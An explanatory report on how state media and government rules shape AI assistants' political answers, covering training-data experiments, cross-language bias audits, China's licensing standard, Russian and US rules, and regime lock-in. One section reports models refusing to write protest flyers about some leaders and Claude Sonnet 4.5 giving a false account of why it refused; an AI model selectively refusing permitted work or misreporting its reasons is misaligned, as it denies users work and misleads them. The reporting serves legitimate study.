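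In the third study, the researchers changed the training data themselves by further training Llama 2, a free Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. The original model described China as an autocracy. After 64,000 articles, the retrained model described it as a democracy and used the party slogan "people's democracy".

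Unscripted state media and ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. This is the best evidence that state media can cause such a shift. It probably exaggerates the size of the effect, because models are more influenced by the text they are trained on last, as the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. In a commercial model's training data, these articles are scattered among trillions of other words.

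The retrained model's lean was strongest in Chinese, so the fourth study looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question, one in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 percent of the time, but for questions unrelated to China the split was about even. With an AI judge, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found a similar lean using questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese websites.

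These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, but not by how much, so a single kinder adjective counts as much as a denial that China is an autocracy. An example from Tang (2026, in *Meta Oversight Board study*) suggests that the difference can be modest. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on how you define democracy.

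Chinese text might also be more favourable to China because people everywhere tend to write warmly about their own country. The sixth study addresses this by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. If patriotism were the whole explanation, models should favour the local government as much in Norwegian as in Turkmen. Models favoured the local government more in the languages of countries with less press freedom, and in those of the freest countries this bias was absent or slightly reversed. Countries with a controlled press also differ in other ways, such as how much their citizens dare to write online. But fear of writing is partly a result of state control, so it would change the explanation only slightly.

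#### Newer models

The models in the published paper are now obsolete, so the team repeated the work on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. According to *Model Audit*, part of the project's website, all nine were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, reports that the newer models had memorised much more state-coordinated media than the old ones. Across 38 countries, the lean towards the government tended to be stronger where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship).

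Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias that appears in all of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were more favourable to Beijing than its English ones only 59 percent of the time, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* also compared models within the same language and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both. A developer could therefore hide a lean from the cross-language test by making it equal in every language. A developer that translated every question into English before answering would also pass.

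The team left out questions that a model had refused in either language. That removed 24 percent of the questions for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and these may well have been the most sensitive ones. *Cross-National Audit* reports a refusal rate of only 2.5 percent for GPT-5.5 in the comparison between countries, so that model's results there are easier to trust.

### Deliberate seeding or gaps in the news

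The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. State media wrote for human readers, and AI developers collected the text. Some people think Russia has tried to influence chatbots deliberately. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard suggested that the network published its claims in the hope that AI models would learn them or find them in searches.

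Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less of this. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claim and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers, or 1 percent, used such a link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones and for treating an answer that called a claim disinformation the same as one that repeated it.

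Almost all the links to Pravda appeared in answers to very specific questions, such as questions about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, which reputable media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find little else. Brandt gives the same explanation, a data void, for why chatbots repeated a false accusation against a Texas Senate candidate.

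But a data void does not rule out deliberate seeding. A gap in the news produces a false answer only if somebody has published a false story to fill it, and a propagandist who understood this would look for gaps. A government can also create gaps at home by keeping journalists from covering a subject. The 13 questions were all in English, a language with plenty of reliable news. The same test in Belarusian, where state media make up a much larger share of web pages, might turn out differently. The questions also mostly tested what chatbots find when they search, whereas Waight and colleagues studied what models learn in training, and a government could fail to influence search results but still influence training.

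### Which leaders a model will criticise

Besides affecting praise, training text may teach a model whom it is risky to criticise. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's decisions about users' posts, asked ten models in March 2026 to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey punish people for criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or no longer enforce them. The Board sent all the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

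On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the free ones. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Free countries | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 percent | 59 percent |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 percent | 35 percent |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 percent | 30 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 percent | 30 percent |
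| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 percent | 30 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 percent | 24 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 percent | 0 percent |

(A separate comparison of Taiwan with the other free countries in the Board's report gives different rates for several models. Its rows for the Google and DeepSeek models appear to have swapped names, since the numbers fit if they are switched back.)

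Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its refusals sometimes included the explanation that it did not write such material about any political leader, which was false because it wrote the flyers against Trump and Charles. Models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

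The law cannot fully explain the refusals, because Taiwan has free speech and the models still refused more requests about it than about one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 48 percent of requests about Taiwan and 8 percent of those about the other free countries. American models may have learned to treat anything connected with Beijing as sensitive, which would also fit the refusals that Liu and colleagues found. The models' developers could explain some of this, but according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to *Fortune*'s questions and Meta declined to comment.

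The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions. The models were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of free countries than those of restrictive ones. But they were less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government than against a free one, often because of the danger to the user. Such a warning may be sensible for someone in Riyadh, but in the coordination models it could help the regime even if the assistant also criticises its human rights record.

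Every model that refused any requests did so far less often for limericks than for flyers, except DeepSeek R1, whose results were mixed. The audit used the models directly, without the extra filters and instructions in consumer apps, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. Two of the ten models refused nothing, so developers can avoid the problem if they want to. Users whose assistant refuses can also try another, as long as their government allows more than one.

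### The missing experiment on users

An audit records what a model writes, but it cannot show whether anyone reads the answer, believes it or acts on it. Pan and Xu point out that the effect of a false answer depends largely on who is asking. People who already know about Liu Xiaobo may ask a chatbot about him only to test it, and a false answer will not fool them. Someone who has just come across his name has no way to tell that the answer is false. Audits give both users' questions the same weight, and they don't account for how many people ask each question.

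The eight-week chatbot experiment suggests that a mild lean in ordinary answers would have little effect. The arguments hidden in its chatbot's answers were stronger than most of the differences between Chinese and English answers, yet they shifted attitudes by only about 0.034 standard deviations. Heavy reframing of every political subject in a censored country could have a larger effect.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people under authoritarian rule to use either a state-aligned assistant or an open one, then follows their beliefs for several months. This would be the obvious way to test whether the assistant changes those beliefs. A few studies come close. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China about their trust in the central government. But a survey cannot show whether an assistant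 changed people's trust or whether trusting people preferred the domestic assistant. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) cites an experiment in which Chinese government chatbots made people more willing to deal with the government online, but this does not show that people believed more strongly in its right to rule.

Another experiment varied where people thought the model came from and whether the topic was political. The model's perceived national origin did not affect how persuasive it was (*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, 2026). If that holds more widely, people may not discount a Chinese assistant's arguments just because it is Chinese. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond if they knew a government had approved the answers.

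Chen and Yang's experiment with free VPNs would be a good model for the missing experiment on how assistants affect their users' political views. Researchers could give some people an open assistant, some a state-aligned one and some neither, and encourage half of each group to ask about the news. They would need to measure people's own opinions, their beliefs about the government's strength and their beliefs about what others think, and finish with a list experiment.

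The number of participants would depend on the size of the effect researchers expected. They would need about 600 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 SD, the estimated effect of free VPN access alone on political attitudes. To have the same chance of detecting 0.034 SD, they would need about 13,600 in each group, or perhaps half that if they adjusted for people's earlier answers.

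Recruiting that many people in China would be very difficult, since political pressure cut short Chen and Yang's recruitment when they wanted fewer than 2,000. Participants could also be in danger if the authorities obtained records of what they had asked. A safer first step would be to run the study in a country with a controlled press where foreign assistants are still legal, because the researchers would be encouraging people to use something they could already use openly.

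## What governments have done about AI assistants

Governments have begun to regulate AI assistants without waiting for measurements of how assistants affect citizens' beliefs. Their laws and official statements show what they want from an assistant and how they try to get it, but cannot show whether assistants have made any regime more or less likely to survive. In China, for example, the effect of chatbots would be very hard to isolate, because the Communist Party had ruled for more than 70 years before it issued rules on them and also controls the newspapers, the courts and the army.

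### China's licensing system

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules require services offered to the public to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that harms the nation's image. Companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt, so they can work with models that ordinary citizens may not use.

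Developers are responsible for what their models write, as if they had published it themselves. If a model produces illegal content, the developer must stop the output, retrain the model and tell the authorities. The developer must also report users who use the service illegally, and keep the records. Officials can demand to know where the training data came from and how workers labelled it, so they can examine the post-training that outside researchers rarely see.

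China requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. The reference to mobilization fits the coordination models, but China had already used the same wording for algorithms that recommend posts and videos, so it does not reflect a particular fear of chatbots.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed this filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had registered with local offices because they run on a model already on the list. In Edmond's model, having many sources can protect citizens, but these 2,200 products offer little of that protection because they all answer to the same regulator.

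#### The test before release

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, describes how to test a model. It took effect in November 2025. Under the standard, developers write banks of test questions covering 31 risks, update them at least once a month and check a random sample of the model's answers.

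| Type of question | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to produce a banned or harmful answer | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | 90 percent of answers acceptable |
| The model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | refuses at least 95 percent |
| The model should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | refuses at most 5 percent |

Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the Chinese standard, which puts its pass marks for refusals in an appendix labelled "for reference". Its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

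The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refuses every political question will fail. Developers therefore have a reason to train models to give the approved answer instead of refusing. This may be part of why successive versions of Qwen refused less and promoted the official account more, although Alibaba could have had other reasons.

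A model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers contain something banned. The test questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but passing does not guarantee a loyal model. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights. Its answer was "Yes", with the explanation that the United Nations and others had documented the violations extensively.

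Developers can add another layer of censorship in the app. Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the audit of Chinese and American models, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that DeepSeek's app deleted her whole conversation when her questions about visiting the Great Wall led to Mao Zedong. When Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek began to list China's Nobel laureates, got as far as the letters "Liu" and erased the answer. An audit that queries the model directly would miss this layer, though it is obvious to users.

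#### Companions and party models

In late 2025, China published draft rules on chatbots that form emotional relationships with users. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw this as a shift from controlling content towards addressing wider social harms such as addiction. The final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, still control content. They ban "historical nihilism", the Chinese Communist Party's term for unwelcome versions of its history, along with content that encourages suicide, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have submitted them.

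These rules exclude assistants used for work, study and factual questions, which the 2023 measures already cover. The distinction may be hard to maintain if people grow attached to the assistant they use for everything.

In May 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that a research institute under China's internet regulator had trained a model partly on the party writings known as Xi Jinping Thought, initially for its own researchers. Such a model probably affects public opinion less than the commercial assistants people use for homework and recipes.

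Foreign assistants are mostly unavailable in mainland China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, and the Great Firewall blocks it. The 2023 measures on generative AI let the regulator order "technical measures" against any foreign service that breaks the rules.

### Russia and other national models

In March 2026, Russia's government proposed restricting ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) traces this to a military doctrine that has treated people's values as a battlefield since at least 2014. By June, the government had dropped the proposed ban. Kodachigov's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (*Izvestia*, 2026) reports that businesses could choose their own models, and that foreign models already used in sensitive areas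 could stay until 2032 if the data remained in Russia.

The Russian law that took effect on 1 September 2026 relies more on rewards. A Russian company can apply to have its model classed as "sovereign" or "national", which brings state support. Interfax (2026) reports that the government may also reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for these models. To qualify, a model must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass an assessment of whether it conforms with Russian law and traditional values.

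When Russia's AI law took effect, nobody had settled how to assess a model's values. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a plan that the digital ministry was drafting with the FSB, Russia's security service. Developers would disclose their filters, laboratories would test the answers and try to get around the safeguards, and the ministry would decide. The plan includes a benchmark based on the list of values in a presidential decree.

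Russia's problem is more basic. Its best-known models depend heavily on Chinese work. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that the state-controlled bank Sber trains GigaChat from scratch but modelled its design on DeepSeek's. Yandex used a Qwen model to build YandexGPT 5 Pro, and T-Bank and the telecoms company MTS also build on Qwen. According to the Atlantic Council, the law allows national models to include foreign components with an open licence, but the developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce the whole model.

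An assistant that passes Russia's values test may therefore have inherited the official Chinese positions that CEIAS found in some of Qwen's answers. Further training in Russia may have removed them, but nobody seems to have checked.

Other governments have intervened on a smaller scale. In July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the same week xAI was rewriting Grok's instructions. In August, the Saudi state-owned company Humain launched an Arabic assistant and advertised its understanding of Islam and local culture. Saudi Arabia has commercial reasons to want a good Arabic assistant, so a national model is not by itself evidence of a plan to control opinion.

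### Neutrality rules in democracies

Elected governments also have views about how assistants should answer. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two conditions. They must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral, and their developers must not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these conditions into contracts.

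There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Officials who use an assistant to summarise evidence or draft letters work for citizens of every party, and a covert slant could affect thousands of decisions. The order lets developers disclose documents such as the system prompt to show that they comply. If agencies insisted on this disclosure, outsiders might learn more about how companies steer their models.

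The case against the order is that there is no agreed test of neutrality, so officials who dislike an answer could call it biased and threaten the contract. The order's examples of bias, such as diversity programmes and critical race theory, all come from the left. Removing a political lean also takes deliberate steering, because models pick up much of their politics from web text before any developer intervenes. Companies tend to sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to please the government could also reach the public.

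Unlike the Chinese rules, the order applies only to what the government buys. A company can turn down a government contract and still sell to the public, and users can choose another assistant.

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. The EU has no rule requiring AI assistants to be politically neutral. A general-purpose assistant with a slight political lean would probably fall outside both provisions, because its developer did not intend it to win votes.

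India briefly went further, advising companies on 1 March 2024 to get government permission before offering undertested models to Indians. The advice followed an answer that Google's Gemini gave in February about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, after which a minister accused Google of breaking the law. Startups and investors objected to the advice, and two weeks later the government replaced it with a version that did not mention permission. In comparing India with China, the wording of their rules is less useful than the fact that India's critics could object publicly and its government gave way.

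### The options for a ruler who fears an assistant

A government worried about what AI assistants might tell its citizens can respond in several ways, but each requires something that some governments lack.

| Response | What the ruler needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | Control of the network and a decent substitute | Users who depended on it may install VPNs |
| License it | Developers who want access to the domestic market | People can still run models on their own computers |
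| Build a rival | Chips, data and engineers | Users may prefer a better foreign assistant |
| Flood its sources | Many articles and a few years | Other publishers are writing too |
| Govern better | Competence, and less corruption | Slow, and costly to those who profit from corruption |

China blocks foreign assistants such as ChatGPT and licenses domestic ones, and each policy makes the other more effective. Licensing would achieve little if people could easily switch to ChatGPT, and blocking it would cause more resentment without good domestic alternatives. China also acted before tens of millions of its citizens relied on a foreign assistant for work. Russia acted late and had weaker substitutes, which may be why it gave up its ban, though officials have not said so.

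Flooding is the only method of control in the table that also works abroad, because developers everywhere collect text from the same web. In the interview with Truex, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, said that propaganda writers may still matter even if few people read their work, because it becomes training data.

A ruler can govern better, which gives an honest assistant better results to report. Mobile internet raised approval of governments in some of the least corrupt countries, and such an assistant might do the same for a ruler whose record is better than citizens expect. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a competent ruler has little reason to fear informed citizens. An incompetent ruler cannot govern better, and a corrupt one would have to give up the money that keeps his allies loyal.

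### The price of control

A censored assistant will sometimes refuse harmless questions. Suppose people ask it 1,000 questions about politics, 100 of which the rules forbid it to answer. A model that barely meets the Chinese standard's requirements for refusals will refuse 95 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so about a third of its refusals will be mistakes. If the developer reduces these mistakes by making refusals less likely, the model will also answer more of the forbidden questions.

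Censorship does not seem to have made Chinese models much worse in general. Pan and Roberts both told Truex that the models perform very well at most tasks, which have nothing to do with politics. Censorship does more damage where practical work involves politics. Roberts has found that DeepSeek refuses to analyse some Chinese legal documents or gets them wrong, so censorship might hinder a lawyer in Shanghai more than a chemist.

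When AI assistants avoid criticizing the government, the ruler may be harmed most, because he learns from criticism what is going wrong. In July 2025, hundreds of Chinese children were found to have lead poisoning from food containing industrial pigments. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about the case at the height of the scandal, it replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health. This answer may have calmed some parents, but it would not have helped them work out who was responsible. Leaders in Beijing might also have wanted to know whether their local officials were to blame.

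An assistant could, in principle, give the ruler better information than he had before. If questions about lead suddenly rose in one county, the capital could learn of a problem before anyone in the county admitted it, even if the assistant answered dishonestly. The 2023 measures forbid companies to hand over users' questions illegally, but also require them to report illegal use. A parent who thinks a question could get her into trouble will not type it, so the capital will not get the warning. A ruler therefore learns most from an assistant when its users feel safe, and visibly punishing people for their questions reduces what he learns.

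Censorship may even make later censorship harder. Roberts described an argument by Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, that AI used to decide which posts to delete has to learn from examples of dangerous posts, which frightened people rarely write. When people suddenly speak openly in a crisis, their language is new to the system, which may let it through. China could ease this problem by using uncensored models internally, as the exemption in its rules allows, but that would not produce examples of things nobody had dared to write.

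### Whether AI can give autocrats stable control

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian use similar reasoning to argue that AI cannot give autocrats stable control. They write mainly about surveillance and predicting who will cause trouble. Any system that makes these predictions needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who come to resent the regime, and if it is high, they miss real opponents.

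Because real opponents are rare, false alarms will outnumber them. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat and a system correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of everyone else. In a city of a million, it will flag 99 of the 100 real threats and about 10,000 people who have done nothing.

Greater accuracy would change this arithmetic, though Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no amount of processing power can. A system that was right about 99.99 percent of people would flag about 100 innocent people along with the 100 threats, and the police could investigate all of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that accuracy will not rise that far, because citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection and local officials falsify the data. During the pandemic, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' health codes red to stop them travelling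 to a protest. The customers learned that the system was a political tool, and the data became a less reliable record of infections.

Others expect AI to strengthen autocrats by replacing the people they depend on. Truex quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that rulers now need people to carry out repression and that there is often a limit to how cruel those people will be. Roberts makes the more cautious point that a government that processes information with machines relies less on officials who have their own reasons to hide things from it. She also thinks information has become easier to censor because AI has concentrated it in a few products, much as television once did. But she and Pan expect citizens to adapt, and Pan thinks it is too early to know who will gain.

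The argument about thresholds is weaker for assistants than for policing, because governments can tolerate many more mistakes in an assistant. A person whom the police wrongly detain may hate the regime for life, but someone whose assistant wrongly refuses a question about the Great Wall will be annoyed and look elsewhere. Anastasopoulos and Lian also concede that AI is good at filtering content with predictable cues, and much of the censorship of assistants is filtering of this kind.

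Iran and China show that a regime can survive even when its technology fails. Iran's street cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code or millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026, but the regime survived by shooting protesters. China abandoned its pandemic controls soon after the protests of November 2022, and the Communist Party stayed in power. In Gerschewski's terms, repression made up for the loss of legitimacy in Iran, and that repression did not require AI.

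### AI as a shield for dissidents

Opponents of a regime can use AI too, most directly to hide who is speaking. Malý and Staunæs argue in *Synthetic dissidents* that repression depends on linking words to a person the state can punish. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election of 2024, journalists still gathered and checked the news, but they stopped appearing on camera and had two AI-generated presenters, La Chama and El Pana, read their reports.

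The Belarusian opposition presented a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar as a candidate in a tightly controlled election. It answered voters' questions and set out their grievances. The government imprisons or exiles real opposition candidates, and the opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya pointed out that the chatbot "cannot be arrested". Malý and Staunæs do not report how many people talked to it or whether it changed anyone's mind.

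A dissident who asks an assistant to help write a leaflet also needs protection from the assistant's operator. A licensed Chinese assistant may refuse, and its developer may have to report the request. An open model on her own laptop leaves no record with any company. The Chinese standard is meant to partly prevent such unmonitored use by requiring licensed models on phones and other devices to check their output against lists of forbidden words and keep safety logs that can be uploaded or exported. It cannot impose these requirements on a model copied from abroad.

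Malý and Staunæs acknowledge that such a shield protects speech better than it helps people organise. In Kuran's theory, people need to see others taking a risk, and an avatar doesn't show them that. Viewers cannot tell whether a thousand synthetic critics represent a thousand frightened citizens or one exile. The government can add to the confusion by creating its own fake dissidents or by claiming that all the others are fake.

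## Whether state-controlled assistants could make a regime permanent

Some people who study the long-term risks of AI fear that it could keep a regime in power more or less forever. They call this lock-in. *What is lock-in?* defines a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. It also gives a stricter definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, in which a single AI authority makes the world's highest-level decisions and its values never change.

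The general definition can apply to one country, but it doesn't specify a probability or a length of time. A regime could reasonably be called permanent if it has at least a 90 percent chance of lasting another century. If a regime has the same chance p of breaking down every year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of breakdown each year | Average remaining life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
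|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 8 years | one in a million | almost zero |
| 4 percent | 25 years | 2 percent | almost zero |
| 2 percent | 50 years | 13 percent | almost zero |
| 1 percent | 100 years | 37 percent | 0.004 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 years | 90 percent | 37 percent |

Cutting the regime's yearly risk of falling from 4 to 2 percent would double its average life, but it would still probably fall within a century. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.1 percent.

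Greater popularity alone is unlikely to make a regime permanent. Suppose a regime has a 4 percent risk of falling each year, and uprisings and lost elections account for a quarter of that risk. An assistant persuasive enough to prevent all of them would cut the annual risk to 3 percent, which would raise the regime's chance of lasting a century from about 2 percent to 5 percent.

However, nobody knows how much AI will change the yearly risk of a regime falling, and this uncertainty makes lock-in more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk stays at 4 percent and a 10 percent chance that AI cuts it to 0.1 percent. The regime has about a 2 percent chance of lasting a century in the first case and a 90 percent chance in the second. Its overall chance is therefore about 11 percent, most of which comes from the unlikely case. Using the average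 risk of 3.6 percent would give only about 3 percent. An argument for lock-in can therefore be worth taking seriously even if it is probably wrong.

### How long autocracies last and how they end

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records the autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It treats a regime as over when the basic rules about who can lead the country change. Iran's last two shahs therefore belong to one regime and the clerics who replaced them to another.

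The data cover 280 regimes and 4,587 country-years (a country-year is one country for one year). The breakdown rate would have been 6.1 percent a year if all the regimes had fallen by 2010, but some were still in power, so the true rate was lower. The annual rate was about 13 percent for military regimes and 2 percent for monarchies. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, a regime would need an annual risk of about 0.1 percent, one-twentieth of the monarchies' rate.

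A country can stay autocratic for much longer than any one of its regimes lasts. More than half of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes led to another autocracy, and fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy. A state-controlled assistant could reinforce this pattern without protecting any particular ruler, because a group that seizes power also gains control of the assistant's operator and can have the assistant defend the new order. State control of information might then become permanent even if regimes kept falling.

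*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) identifies more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies. It counts smaller changes as the end of a regime than Geddes and colleagues do. For example, it divides the Shahs' rule in Iran at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. For the countries and years that both data sets cover, it lists 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues list 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes.

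Whether a regime is locked in depends partly on how much it can change and still count as the same regime. The Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949, but it gave up much of Mao's economic doctrine within a few years of his death.

In Djuve and colleagues' data, regimes most often ended through coups or changes guided by the people in power. Soldiers and politicians carry these out, so an assistant for the general public would not prevent them directly. It might still help prevent them by maintaining public support for the leader, because insiders are probably more willing to abandon a leader who has lost that support.

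Low incomes and slow or negative growth also made breakdown more likely. An assistant cannot end a recession by persuading people that foreigners caused it. If AI made a country much richer, that might stabilise its regime more than anything an assistant said about politics.

### Why some people expect regimes to become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), asks why totalitarian regimes, which use terror and an all-embracing ideology to remake human behaviour, did not last longer. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, he argues, the weak point was succession, because less committed leaders took over when Stalin and Mao died.

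Caplan denies that economic failure forced these changes. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He thinks the new leaders had lost faith, mainly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with those countries, as North Korea has done, but it would then fall behind them and become easier to overthrow.

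This account seems to conflict with Djuve and colleagues' finding that poor economic performance makes regime breakdown more likely. Both could be right, since terror can keep a regime in power despite economic failure, and few regimes have used as much terror as Stalin's. Caplan acknowledges that he has very few cases to learn from.

In "The Totalitarian Threat," Bryan Caplan concludes that the main dangers are technologies that solve the problem of succession and a world government, which would leave no freer country for comparison. He estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. Most of the risk he sees therefore depends on political unification, which an assistant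 controlled by one state would do little to bring about.

*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can) could solve the problem of succession. Doctrines change partly because founders die and their heirs interpret the doctrine differently. An institution could instead preserve its doctrine in an AI system, keep many identical copies, compare them to find errors, and consult the system about each new dispute. If AI also did the work of officials and soldiers, the institution would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years if no outside power were strong enough to stop it.

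A more modest argument is that AI tutors could pass an ideology on to children more reliably than people do. Ideologies lose followers partly because parents and teachers pass them on imperfectly, and because children encounter other ideas. An AI tutor could teach every child the same doctrine for years and answer each child's doubts. Families who feared manipulation by other groups' AI might also keep their children away from it, which would isolate each group further. The Chinese textbook study supports a small part of this argument, since a new curriculum changed students' attitudes and the change lasted nearly three years. But nobody has evidence that AI tutors would do better, or that the effect would reach the students' own children.

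Published estimates of the overall risk are rough guesses. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as a weak point of that argument and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

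### Replacing rival sources

An assistant would be most useful to a regime if people stopped getting information anywhere else. Jennifer Pan told Truex that if people came to use the same few models both to write and to learn about the world, whoever controlled those models would have "a lot of sway". She was less worried about persuasion in an election where every side has AI.

The Beijing experiment showed that people can neglect uncensored sources even when access is free. But this is weak evidence that state-controlled assistants could make a regime permanent, because demand for outside information can rise quickly in a crisis, as it did in China early in the pandemic.

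Persuasion fades, so an assistant would also have to keep repeating its message. Nobody has tested a chatbot doing this for longer than eight weeks. East German schools and newspapers repeated the official doctrine for 40 years, yet the regime collapsed within a few months in 1989.

People may also discount what they hear from a source they know the state controls. Describing his unpublished research on the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, Truex said his impression was that Chinese readers know it is propaganda, allow for its bias and still learn something from it. Users could treat a national assistant the same way. However, the textbook study found that obvious state control did not prevent persuasion, so a regime might keep some influence even over users who knew it controlled the assistant.

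Distrust doesn't necessarily help the opposition. Pan mentioned a theoretical model in which political interests fund media outlets, and even fully rational readers learn less because they are unsure which information to believe. People who trust neither the government nor its critics may be hard to organise as well as hard to convert.

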